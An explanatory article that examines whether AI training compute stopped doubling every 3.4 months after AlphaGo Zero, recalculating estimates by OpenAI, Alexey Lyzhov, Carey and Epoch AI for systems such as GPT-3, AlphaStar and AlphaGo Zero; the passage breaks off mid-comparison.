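# Did AI training compute stop doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero? Alexey Lyzhov's 2021 finding and later estimates

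## What did OpenAI's "AI and Compute" measure, and what did it predict?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of an AI model. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In 2021, Alexey Lyzhov argued in a short online post that this growth had almost stopped at about the time OpenAI published. The disagreement matters for forecasting because people who expected rapid AI progress had relied on the trend, and compute that doubles every 3.4 months soon becomes too expensive for any budget.

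People track training compute mainly because they can measure it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) names three inputs to progress in AI (better algorithms, more data and more compute) and notes that the first two are hard to quantify. Danny Hernandez, who did the analysis with Dario Amodei, said in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, that the work showed compute was very measurable and worth some attention, but not that it mattered more than the other two inputs. Measuring compute also leaves out how well developers use each operation. Hernandez later found that matching the accuracy of a well-known 2012 network took 25 times less compute by 2018.

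Regulators now use the same quantity. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or images. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

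### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication. OpenAI counted the two separately, and counted each as one operation however many digits of precision the chip worked with. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed. In this subject the two are easy to mix up.)

OpenAI measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. Like the kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time, which gives an amount. The European thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP are about 1,160 and 116,000 petaflop/s-days.

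Compute that doubles every 3.4 months doubles 12/3.4, or about 3.53, times a year. It therefore grows by a factor of 2^3.53, or about 11.5, each year, which OpenAI describes more loosely as a factor of ten. Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computer chips, has a doubling time of about two years, or growth of 41% a year.

### Fifteen systems and 300,000-fold growth

The analysis appeared on 16 May 2018. Its chart shows fifteen systems, from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which the London laboratory DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go and other board games. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. Not every system set a compute record. DQN, a DeepMind network that played Atari games,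 used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, two hundred times less than AlexNet.

Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, compute rose more than 300,000-fold, and the chart's line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months. OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, with 3.43 in the caption, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records. People who responded in 2018 therefore use 3.5.

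The 300,000-fold increase and the 3.4-month doubling time are consistent. A 300,000-fold increase takes about 18.2 doublings, which at 3.4 months each is 62 months, or a little over five years. That roughly matches the time between AlexNet's competition win in autumn 2012 and DeepMind's publication of AlphaGo Zero in October 2017.

The trend does not seem to depend on AlphaGo Zero, its very large final data point. OpenAI put Google's neural machine translation system of September 2016 at 79 petaflop/s-days, about 14,000 times AlexNet's compute four years earlier, which also implies a doubling every 3.5 months. The figure of 79 is uncertain, however, because OpenAI had to adjust for differences between Google's production model and the published one. The production model trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data, but in one pass instead of ten, so OpenAI multiplied by 32, roughly the geometric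 mean of a range from 10 to 100.

Compute rose partly because chips improved, but the main cause throughout was that researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. By OpenAI's account, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors (GPUs). From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100 GPUs, each several times faster than the earlier ones. After that, new methods let researchers spread one training run over many more chips, and Google's custom AI chips, called TPUs, arrived. In 2019 OpenAI added older systems back to 1959 and found that their compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

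### How OpenAI counted, with AlexNet as the example

OpenAI preferred to count operations directly when a paper described its network in enough detail. For AlexNet, the calculation starts with the 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps needed to process one image. Each step is two operations, which doubles the count. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the network. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is three times the forward pass alone. The network went through a training set of 1.2 million images 90 times. These rounded inputs give about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI reported 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

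Where a paper gave too little detail, OpenAI worked from chip time instead. The AlexNet paper reported training for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. Chips never run at their peak for a whole training run, so OpenAI multiplied by a utilization of 33%, a figure based on its own experience. Multiplying two chips by 5.5 days, the peak speed and 0.33 gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

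The appendix gives both estimates for five systems:

| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Automated network design | 22 | 31 |

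The widest gap is about 40%, but OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two to three. An error that large would hardly affect the overall trend. If AlphaGo Zero's figure were three times too high, the rise would be 100,000-fold and the doubling time would go from 3.4 months to about 3.7. The error would matter much more when comparing AlphaGo Zero with a single later model, as Lyzhov did. The appendix also includes no calculation for AlphaGo Zero, whose compute is harder to count than an image classifier's because it generated its training data by playing against itself.

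### What OpenAI said about the future

OpenAI wrote in the post that the trend could continue "for several more years" "if sufficient economic incentive exists", but it made no firm forecast. It noted that many start-ups were developing chips specifically for AI, and that some of the new methods for spreading a run over more chips could in principle be combined. It also argued that spending could grow, because the largest runs used hardware that had cost single-digit millions of dollars, companies already owned much larger fleets of chips for running finished models, and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

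However, "AI and Compute" also said that cost would eventually stop the growth in the number of chips, and physics would stop the growth in their efficiency. It said that past trends could not show how long this one would last. It concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This only warns against ruling out further growth at that pace, so a stall soon afterwards would not strictly contradict it. OpenAI was, if anything, more hesitant in the 2019 addendum, where it described itself as "very uncertain" about future compute.

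Six weeks after the post that people usually cite, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, went much further and gave Congress a definite prediction. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he stated "We expect this trend to continue" and cited more than 45 hardware start-ups that OpenAI was following. On 26 June 2018 he told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the growth to last another five years on proven hardware alone. He compared the rise so far to a phone battery going from lasting a day to lasting 800 years, and the next five years to a further jump, to 100 million years. That second step is a factor of 125,000, close to the roughly 145,000 that a 3.5-month doubling time gives over five years.

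### The argument that the trend had to end

Ryan Carey (2018) responded in July with *Interpreting AI compute trends*, which calculated how fast the cost of experiments was rising. Compute per experiment was growing tenfold roughly every year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the recent one. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising almost as fast as its compute.

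Carey roughly estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The final run would have cost $35 million at the public rental price of Google's chips, and he guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. He assumed a limit of $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share that went to the Manhattan Project. He also allowed for new hardware that might make computation a thousand times cheaper than the price trend implied.

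His footnotes contain a slip. He used 0.969, the number of years in which compute grew tenfold, as if it were the number of tenfold rises in a year. This gave him a tenfold rise in cost every 1.13 to 1.39 years, where the correct range is 1.05 to 1.28. The conclusion barely changes:

| Most that anyone would spend on one experiment | Years until the trend reaches it, from Carey's footnotes | The same, corrected |
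|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (private company) | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
| $200 billion (US government) | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| $200 billion, with computation 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. For private companies without a hardware breakthrough, it would end during 2022, a year before the end of Brockman's five-year prediction. Carey noticed the conflict and called the prediction bold.

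The strength of this argument is that even a tenfold error in the starting cost or the spending ceiling moves the end date by little more than a year. The assumption about prices has also held up reasonably well. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. At that rate it grows tenfold in a little under six years, which is inside Carey's range. His $20 billion looks less like a hard ceiling than it did, since Quartz (2026) reports a projection of $50 billion for OpenAI's computing in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017. But that sum covers all the company's computing, while Carey's was for a single experiment.

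Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the extrapolation in *AI and Compute*, a report for a Georgetown University research center. They priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450, roughly a twelfth of what Carey's figures imply, and still found that a single training run on the trend line would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Halving the price of computation every two years would delay this only until May 2027.

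Carey said his figures were upper bounds on how long the trend could last, and that growth could end sooner if AI research turned out to be less useful economically. He still thought a few more years of growth at that rate would matter. Another three and a half years would bring the largest experiment past 7 million petaflop/s-days, his median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. He thought human-level AI might arrive before or after such milestones.

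Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018) questioned the excitement about the trend, which OpenAI had presented as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond current ones. Garfinkel pointed out that observers already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. In 2018 they learned that the improvement had taken far more compute than they had thought, so each unit of compute had produced less improvement. They had also overestimated how long the growth could last, for the reasons Carey gave. If compute was the main driver of progress, they should therefore expect a slowdown fairly soon, and some disappointment at how far AI had come by then. Garfinkel noted that people in other fields usually interpret such trends this way. For example, nobody takes it as good news when drug companies spend exponentially more to find new medicines at a steady rate.

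He did see one way the argument could fail. If some level of compute, perhaps that of the human brain, is nearly enough by itself for very capable AI, then faster growth means reaching that level sooner, whatever the returns have been so far. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make that case convincingly. Hernandez gave it more weight, and suggested in the 2020 interview that human brains may be little more than scaled-up chimpanzee brains, so a modest increase in compute can sometimes make a very large difference. Even so, he called his own finding only "a modest update" towards faster progress. He agreed that progress would probably slow if compute had been driving it and the trend ended. According to Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), the trend had already ended two years before that interview.

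## What did Lyzhov show in 2021, and do his figures hold up?

Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* consists of four paragraphs and a chart. He published it in April 2021 on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. It was online by 18 April, when someone linked to it in a comment on another post.

Lyzhov took OpenAI's chart and added his own estimates for large experiments that came out later. As far as he knew, nobody had run a bigger one than those he showed. He concluded that the compute of the largest training run had gone through less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, against about ten between 2015 and 2018. (Ten is roughly what a 3.4-month doubling time gives over three years.)

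Lyzhov also estimated that a training run on the trend line in April 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in May 2020. He thought GPT-3 might have cost $5 million to $12 million to train, and that chips had not improved much since, so he put the cost of such a run at $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Multiplying his GPT-3 figures by 100 gives $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion, and he did not explain why his range was wider.

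Several of Lyzhov's estimates for individual systems are wrong, two of them by a factor of almost six. The errors barely affect his finding, because it depends almost entirely on two systems, GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero.

### GPT-3 against AlphaGo Zero

Epoch AI puts GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. Lyzhov gave no number for AlphaGo Zero in his text, but he described 2.02 × 10^23 FLOP as about the same and 1.8 × 10^23 as slightly below, so he must have taken it to be roughly 2 × 10^23. By that figure, GPT-3 used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives this ratio and attributes it to Lyzhov.

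OpenAI's own figure for AlphaGo Zero was a little lower, about 1,800 petaflop/s-days or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Using it raises the ratio to 2.0, almost exactly one doubling.

AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, and GPT-3 followed 31 months later. Growth of 1.5 times over that period is 0.58 doublings, so the doubling time is 53 months, or more than four years. With the ratio of 2.0, the doubling time is 31 months. Both imply slower growth than Moore's law. OpenAI's trend would have produced about nine doublings in that time, a factor of about 560. Sevilla and colleagues summarize Lyzhov's result more cautiously, as a doubling time of more than two years.

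His claim that nobody had published a larger training run than GPT-3's has held up well. Epoch AI has since collected compute estimates for hundreds of notable models, and none that appeared before his post used more than GPT-3. The first to pass it was Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a language model that AI21 Labs released in August 2021, at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Lyzhov's calculations leave out some big systems, but all of them used far less compute than GPT-3. The omitted systems include OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 (6.7 × 10^22 FLOP), and Google's language models mT5-XXL and Switch (8.2 × 10^22 FLOP each).

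### The argument over AlphaStar

Lyzhov gave his calculations in a comment under the post. He based every estimate on chip time and assumed 33% utilization, as OpenAI had. When a reader asked where the 33% came from, he said he had seen it in machine-learning publications and it seemed reasonable, but he had no source at hand.

The longest discussion was about AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. According to a passage from DeepMind's paper that a reader quoted, DeepMind trained twelve agents, each on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days. Lyzhov's calculation runs as follows:

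- 12 agents × 44 days × 86,400 seconds = 4.56 × 10^7 agent-seconds
- × 32 TPUs for each agent = 1.46 × 10^9 TPU-seconds
- × 4.2 × 10^14 operations a second at peak = 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP
- × 0.33 utilization = 2.02 × 10^23 FLOP

This made AlphaStar about equal to AlphaGo Zero, two years later.

A reader objected that an earlier calculation on LessWrong, by the user avturchin, had reached 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve times as much. It used DeepMind's first blog post about AlphaStar, from January 2019, and assumed 600 agents, each trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs at 50% utilization. Those inputs do give 2.4 × 10^24. By that figure, AlphaStar would have used 12 to 15 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had fifteen months earlier. OpenAI's trend implied a factor of about 21, so it would have looked roughly intact.

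Lyzhov replied that avturchin had probably misread an unclear sentence. DeepMind had written that it ran the league of agents for 14 days, with 16 TPUs for each agent. This did not mean that all 600 agents had trained for the full 14 days. DeepMind added new agents during the run by copying existing ones, and in its chart the newer agents far outperformed the older ones. Lyzhov inferred that the older agents had stopped learning and served only as opponents. He suggested that each agent might have trained for only one six-hundredth of the 14 days.

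His alternative is probably too low, since it implies that only one agent was learning at any time and that the total was about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. But he was right to prefer the later paper. It covers an upgraded version that, by his account, used more compute than the first, and it distinguishes the twelve agents in training from the hundreds of saved copies. The higher estimate would also have extended the trend only briefly. GPT-3 would have used about an eighth of AlphaStar's compute, so the record would have stopped rising in January 2019 instead of October 2017.

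Another reader made a correction in the other direction, writing that Lyzhov's figure for AlphaStar was too high because Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards. This reader put the total at 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Lyzhov had used the speed of a board, and TOP500's *Google Offers Glimpse of Third Generation TPU Processor* reported from pictures of the hardware that a board carries four chips. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a peak of 1.23 × 10^14 operations a second for one chip. With that speed, the calculation gives 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

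The correction may not be right, because it assumes that DeepMind meant 32 chips when it wrote 32 TPUs. Google Cloud uses "a single v3 TPU" for a unit with four chips and eight cores. If DeepMind counted the same way, Lyzhov's original reading was correct and the total is 2.4 × 10^23 at Google's listed speed. Epoch AI now gives 1.1 × 10^23, between that and the corrected figure. Its estimate would fit 32 chips running at about 60% of their peak, although *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, describes 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

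### The other estimates

Lyzhov based his calculations for three of Google's systems and for BigGAN, an image generator, on the number of TPU cores. He assumed that each board had four cores. Google lists two cores per chip, so a four-chip board has eight, and Lyzhov's figure for the speed of each core was almost twice the real one.

A second, larger error affects Lyzhov's figures for two models from GShard, a Google machine translation project. Both figures are a tenth of what his formula gives. One model has 600 billion parameters but uses only some of them for any given word. It took 22 core-years to train, for which the formula gives 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, but he wrote 2.4 × 10^21. The other model is "dense", meaning that it uses all its parameters every time. It has only 2.3 billion parameters but took 235.5 core-years. The formula gives 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP for it, but he wrote 2.6 × 10^22.

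The table compares his figures with a recalculation that keeps his training times and 33% utilization but uses Google's numbers for cores and speed. For systems that did not run on TPUs, the recalculation only redoes his arithmetic.

| System | Lyzhov (FLOP) | Recalculated (FLOP) | Epoch AI (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^22 if chips, 2.4 × 10^23 if boards | 1.1 × 10^23 |
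| Meena (chatbot) | 1.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| GShard, dense (translation) | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| GShard, 600 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^22 | – |
| Image GPT, large version (images) | 6.5 × 10^21 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 8.1 × 10^21 |
| Image GPT, largest version | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^22 | – |
| BigGAN (images) | 3 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^21 | – |
| AlphaFold (protein structure) | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^20 |

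Lyzhov's entry for Meena is the most reassuring. Google trained the model for 30 days on a full pod of 2,048 cores. With the correct number of cores per board, Lyzhov's method reproduces Epoch AI's compute figure.

The estimate for the dense GShard model is the least settled. Epoch AI's value is about a third of the recalculated one, and would be right only if the chips averaged about 10% of their peak speed. Epoch AI, like OpenAI, counts operations when it can, which may explain the gap.

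The figures for Image GPT, which OpenAI built to generate pictures, are rough for another reason. OpenAI reported that the large version's training time was about 2,500 days on a single V100 graphics chip, but Lyzhov found no compute data for the largest version. He estimated it by multiplying the large version's compute by five, because compute had risen by about that factor between the same two sizes among GPT-3's smaller versions. Epoch AI's figure for the large version is higher than his, mainly because Epoch AI assumed a higher peak speed for the chip.

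For BigGAN he assumed 48 hours of training, although its developers had written that most of their models took between 24 and 48. He acknowledged in the comments that the assumption might be wrong. BigGAN and AlphaFold are so far below the record that no plausible correction to their figures could matter.

None of these corrections overturns the conclusion. The largest upward correction applies to the dense GShard model, which even at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP used half as much compute as GPT-3. The highest reasonable estimate for any system comes from assuming that AlphaStar's TPU count refers to boards and that utilization was 50%. AlphaStar would then have used 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP and replaced GPT-3 as the largest run, but that is still only 1.8 times Lyzhov's figure for AlphaGo Zero. On OpenAI's trend, a system released at the same time as GPT-3 should have used about 10^26 FLOP.

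### Was the shortfall really a factor of 100?

His claim that the trend line stood at 100 times GPT-3's compute is harder to reproduce. April 2021 was 42 months after AlphaGo Zero, which at one doubling every 3.4 months gives 12.4 doublings, or growth of about 5,200 times. GPT-3 used 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, so the trend line stood at about 3,500 times GPT-3. At Lyzhov's prices, a run of that size would have cost $17 billion to $42 billion, which is close to or above Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a private company.

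The factor of 100 also doesn't fit well with Lyzhov's own comparison of doublings. If compute should have doubled ten times in three years but doubled less than once, it fell short by a factor of at least 500.

The explanation seems to be that OpenAI's line of best fit runs well below AlphaGo Zero, because many of the fifteen systems it was fitted to did not set compute records. Eight of them are enough to show this: AlexNet, DQN, Seq2Seq, VGG, Deep Speech 2, Neural Architecture Search, Google's translation system and AlphaGo Zero. A line that doubles every 3.4 months and passes through their average date and geometric mean compute reaches about 200 times GPT-3's compute in April 2021. AlphaGo Zero used about thirteen times the compute the line gives for its date. The result depends heavily on which systems are included. Without DQN, which used by far the least compute of the eight, the line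 reaches nearly 500 times GPT-3's compute.

Lyzhov's figure is a plausible reading of the chart and probably not a mistake. It measures how far GPT-3's training compute fell below what a typical large system of its time would have used if the trend had continued. Anyone who quotes it as the shortfall since AlphaGo Zero understates that shortfall by a factor of about 35. The lower figure is the more cautious choice for his argument.

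### How much can three years show?

Lyzhov's evidence covers a short period and very few record runs, so it is good evidence that the 3.4-month trend had broken but weak evidence about what would replace it. New records come in jumps, and growth measured from just after a jump will tend to look slow. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master as more than ten times larger than anything before them. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setting runs, because outliers are likely to dominate the results. They also object that both OpenAI and Lyzhov used small samples and assumed that all large systems followed a single trend.

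Lyzhov could also count only what laboratories had published. Rahman and colleagues note that laboratories may train large models without announcing them, and that nobody knows how many such models exist. This seems a minor worry for 2018 to 2021. To restore the trend, a hidden run would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's training compute, which by Lyzhov's estimate would have cost at least $200 million. A secret model somewhat larger than GPT-3 is more plausible, but it would have made little difference to his finding.

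One reader of the post relayed a recent remark by Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows the growth of AI models, that disruptions to supply and demand were one cause of the slowdown and that it might be temporary. There was a chip shortage at the time, and Sevilla and colleagues cite news reports from December 2020 and March 2021 about its effects on data-center chips and cloud computing. Those dates fit the months after GPT-3 better than the two and a half years before it, so a shortage can explain at most the last part of the slowdown. Another reader thought the obstacle was money, because research budgets are finite and a company that pays for a still larger model needs to expect either revenue or a worthwhile experiment. Lyzhov did not offer a cause or a forecast. Jurassic-1-Jumbo passed GPT-3 in training compute four months after his post, but only by about a fifth.

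Only an error in Lyzhov's compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero could still overturn his result. GPT-3 would have been on OpenAI's trend if AlphaGo Zero had used about 370 times less compute than he assumed, and Epoch AI now lists it at roughly 300 times less. The errors in his other estimates are far smaller.

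## Does the finding depend on how AlphaGo Zero is counted?

The near-stall depends on how AlphaGo Zero is counted, but the slowdown probably doesn't. AlphaGo Zero was trained by playing games against itself to produce data and adjusting its network to fit that data. The games took several hundred times as many operations as the adjustments. OpenAI's and Lyzhov's figures are so large that they must include the games, while Epoch AI's current figure seems to leave them out.

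### Where AlphaGo Zero's operations went

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from random play, without human games. Its single neural network took a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation followed a promising line of play to a position the search had not yet examined, which the network then evaluated. The program chose its move according to how often the search had tried each one.

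After each game, DeepMind had a record of how the search had rated the possible moves in every position and who won. It trained the network to predict both, and the improved network played the next games.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The second lasted 40 days, produced 29 million games, and used a network twice as deep, with 40 blocks of two layers each. OpenAI's figure is about right for the second run and far too high for the first.

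The paper gives enough detail to count the operations. Each layer has 256 filters, which look at a 3 × 3 patch of the board across 256 channels. That makes about 590,000 weights, which the network applies at all 361 points of the board. Over 80 layers this comes to 1.7 × 10^10 multiply-and-add steps, or 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP, for one evaluation of one position. Silver and colleagues do not give the average length of a game, so the self-play calculation assumes 200 moves:

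- 29 million games × 200 moves = 5.8 × 10^9 moves
- × 1,600 evaluations for each move = 9.3 × 10^12 evaluations
- × 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP = 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

DeepMind adjusted the network using 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. As with AlexNet, a training step takes about three times as many operations as a single evaluation:

- 3.1 million batches × 2,048 positions = 6.3 × 10^9 positions
- × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP = 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

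Self-play therefore took almost 500 times as many operations as the gradient updates (the adjustments to the network). The ratio is so large because each move required 1,600 evaluations but produced only one position to train on. DeepMind used each position about 1.1 times on average, and each use took as many operations as three evaluations.

Even the test games took roughly 20 times as much compute as the gradient updates. After every 1,000 batches, DeepMind played the new version of the network against the best one so far in a 400-game match to decide which should generate the next data. These matches added 1.24 million games and about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP over the whole run.

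The timings in the paper also suggest that generating games took much more compute than training the network. DeepMind trained the network on 64 GPUs. Each search took about 0.4 seconds, so to play all those games in 40 days, it must have been running about 670 searches at once. The imbalance is smaller in some later programs. In a long training run of KataGo, an open-source Go program, about 40 of the 46 GPUs generated games and at most four trained the main network.

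The self-play figure is rough, and it is twice OpenAI's figure of 1.6 × 10^23. Games may have been shorter than 200 moves, since the program usually resigned when it was clearly losing. Some simulations also needed no new evaluation, because the 40-day version could look up positions it had already reached by a different order of moves. If half the simulations needed no new evaluation, the two figures would agree. The gradient-update figure is much more certain, because it doesn't depend on game length or the details of the search.

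### Is AlphaGo Zero an outlier?

When Sevilla and colleagues compared their trends with OpenAI's in 2022, a reader objected in the comments that two DeepMind programs had a huge influence on the result. One was AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online in January 2017. In the data of the time, it had used 22 times as much compute as anything before it. The other, AlphaGo Zero, doubled Master's compute in October 2017, and nothing passed it until August 2021.

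The reader thought this explained why the trend had looked different at different times. When OpenAI did its analysis, the two programs were near the end of the data, so they made growth look steeper. By 2022 they were in the first half of the period for large models, so they made growth look slower. The reader believed DeepMind had been more willing to use compute on Go than anyone had been on any other model.

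One of the paper's authors replied that they personally sympathized with this view. Removing the two programs had not changed the central estimate of growth across all models, but it had made the data much less noisy. It mattered more for record-setting models, where a trend line fitted much better without them.

The record stood until August 2021, so the data then put AlphaGo Zero slightly above GPT-3, as the rough calculation above does. By that count, the record did not rise at all between October 2017 and Lyzhov's post in April 2021, so his estimate that it rose by half was too high.

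DeepMind's own results lend some support to the argument that AlphaGo Zero is an outlier. The three-day run produced a system that won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. By the same method of counting, that run took about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the longer run. DeepMind chose to use much more compute than it needed for a striking result. But developers of record-setting systems usually choose to use unusually large amounts of compute, so this alone is a weak reason to exclude one.

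Epoch AI gave a better reason when it tested the effect in 2024. It noted that both programs spent most of their training compute on simulating games to generate data, which made them unusual examples of machine learning. It then estimated growth among "frontier" models, meaning those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, with and without the two programs:

| Data up to May 2024 | Growth a year since the slowdown (90% interval) | Doubling time | Best date for the slowdown |
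|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 3.3 times (2.8–4.1) | 7.0 months | January 2018 |
| Without them | 4.2 times (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months | January 2018 |

A slowdown appears with or without the AlphaGo programs. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the data, a trend that slowed down did better than a constant one every time in both cases. The evidence was weaker without the AlphaGo programs but still strong.

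The estimates of 3.3 and 4.2 both assume that the trend bends at the break without jumping, and the gap between them depends on that assumption. On the full data, a model that also allows a jump fits better by Epoch AI's main statistical measure, and it gives growth of 4.4 times a year since mid-2018. With that model, including the AlphaGo programs hardly lowers the estimate of later growth. Epoch AI warned that the growth rates and the date of the slowdown were sensitive to such choices, and it was not confident in its interpretation.

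None of these rates is close to a stall. But they cover the years up to 2024, so they include a long period of growth after Lyzhov's post and cannot show how fast compute grew between 2018 and 2021.

### Epoch AI's much lower figure

Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, the same figure the calculation above gives for gradient updates alone. (The paper describes the first of the 40 blocks as having one layer instead of two, which would lower the result to 6.4 × 10^20.) AlphaGo Master's figure is 3.4 × 10^20, so AlphaGo Zero's is still about twice as large, and both estimates have fallen by a similar factor.

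Epoch AI now appears to leave out self-play, judging by this match. That fits its guide to the database, where Epoch AI says that training compute should come from a direct report or from a calculation "via GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates". Epoch AI also seems to record the compute used to generate synthetic data separately, because a copy of its list of fields on DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, has a column for it. But Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which has entries up to July 2025, doesn't mention recounting the AlphaGo programs.

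The lower figures probably date from 2025 or later. In a comparison of Chinese and other models, based on data from 7 January 2025, Epoch AI still removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as outliers. Neither would be an outlier at its current figure, although Epoch AI may have removed them just to follow its earlier practice.

Epoch AI doesn't seem to count every game-playing system this way. Its figure for AlphaStar, 1.1 × 10^23, is in the range of a chip-time estimate, which includes everything the counted chips did, whether playing or learning. It lists AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, at only 1.1 × 10^20, and OpenAI Five at 6.7 × 10^22. Its definition allows either method, so the table may well mix them. One odd result is that the table now lists AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, with three times the compute of AlphaGo Zero.

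The better count depends on the purpose. Forecasts of spending should include self-play, because DeepMind had to do that computation and it makes up nearly all of the $35 million that Carey estimated the final run would have cost at public prices. There is a good case for leaving self-play out when comparing AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3. GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written, so its training compute includes nothing for producing the data.

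Lyzhov counted self-play, which was fair as a test of OpenAI's trend because OpenAI had counted it too. Anyone who uses the lower figure, which excludes self-play, has to use it in OpenAI's chart as well as Lyzhov's. That reduces the rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero from more than 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold.

### The comparison without AlphaGo

With the lower figure, AlphaGo Zero did not hold the compute record, because Google's neural machine translation system, GNMT, had used ten times as much a year earlier. Measuring growth from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 is therefore misleading. GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute 31 months later, a doubling every 3.5 months, which makes it look as if OpenAI's trend had continued.

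GNMT is a better starting point. Like GPT-3, it learned from existing text, so the treatment of self-play doesn't affect the comparison. The doubling times below follow from the compute figures and dates in Epoch AI's table, but they are not Epoch AI's own estimates:

| From | To | Months | Growth in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (September 2012) | GNMT (September 2016) | 48 | 14,000 times | 3.5 months |
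| GNMT (September 2016) | GPT-3 (May 2020) | 44 | 47 times | 7.9 months |

On this view, compute still grew by a factor of about 2.9 a year, but that was less than half the earlier pace. A model released at the same time as GPT-3 would have used about 170 times as much compute as GPT-3 did if OpenAI's trend had continued from GNMT.

GNMT's compute is uncertain because the factor of 32 in OpenAI's estimate could have been anything from 10 to 100. Growth slows after GNMT at both ends of that range. With a factor of 10, the doubling time rises from 4.0 months before GNMT to 6.1 months after it. With a factor of 100, it rises from 3.1 months to 11.3 months.

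The choice of midpoint matters more. ResNeXt-101 32x48d, an image-recognition network from May 2018, used 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly more than GNMT. If it replaces GNMT, the slowdown disappears:

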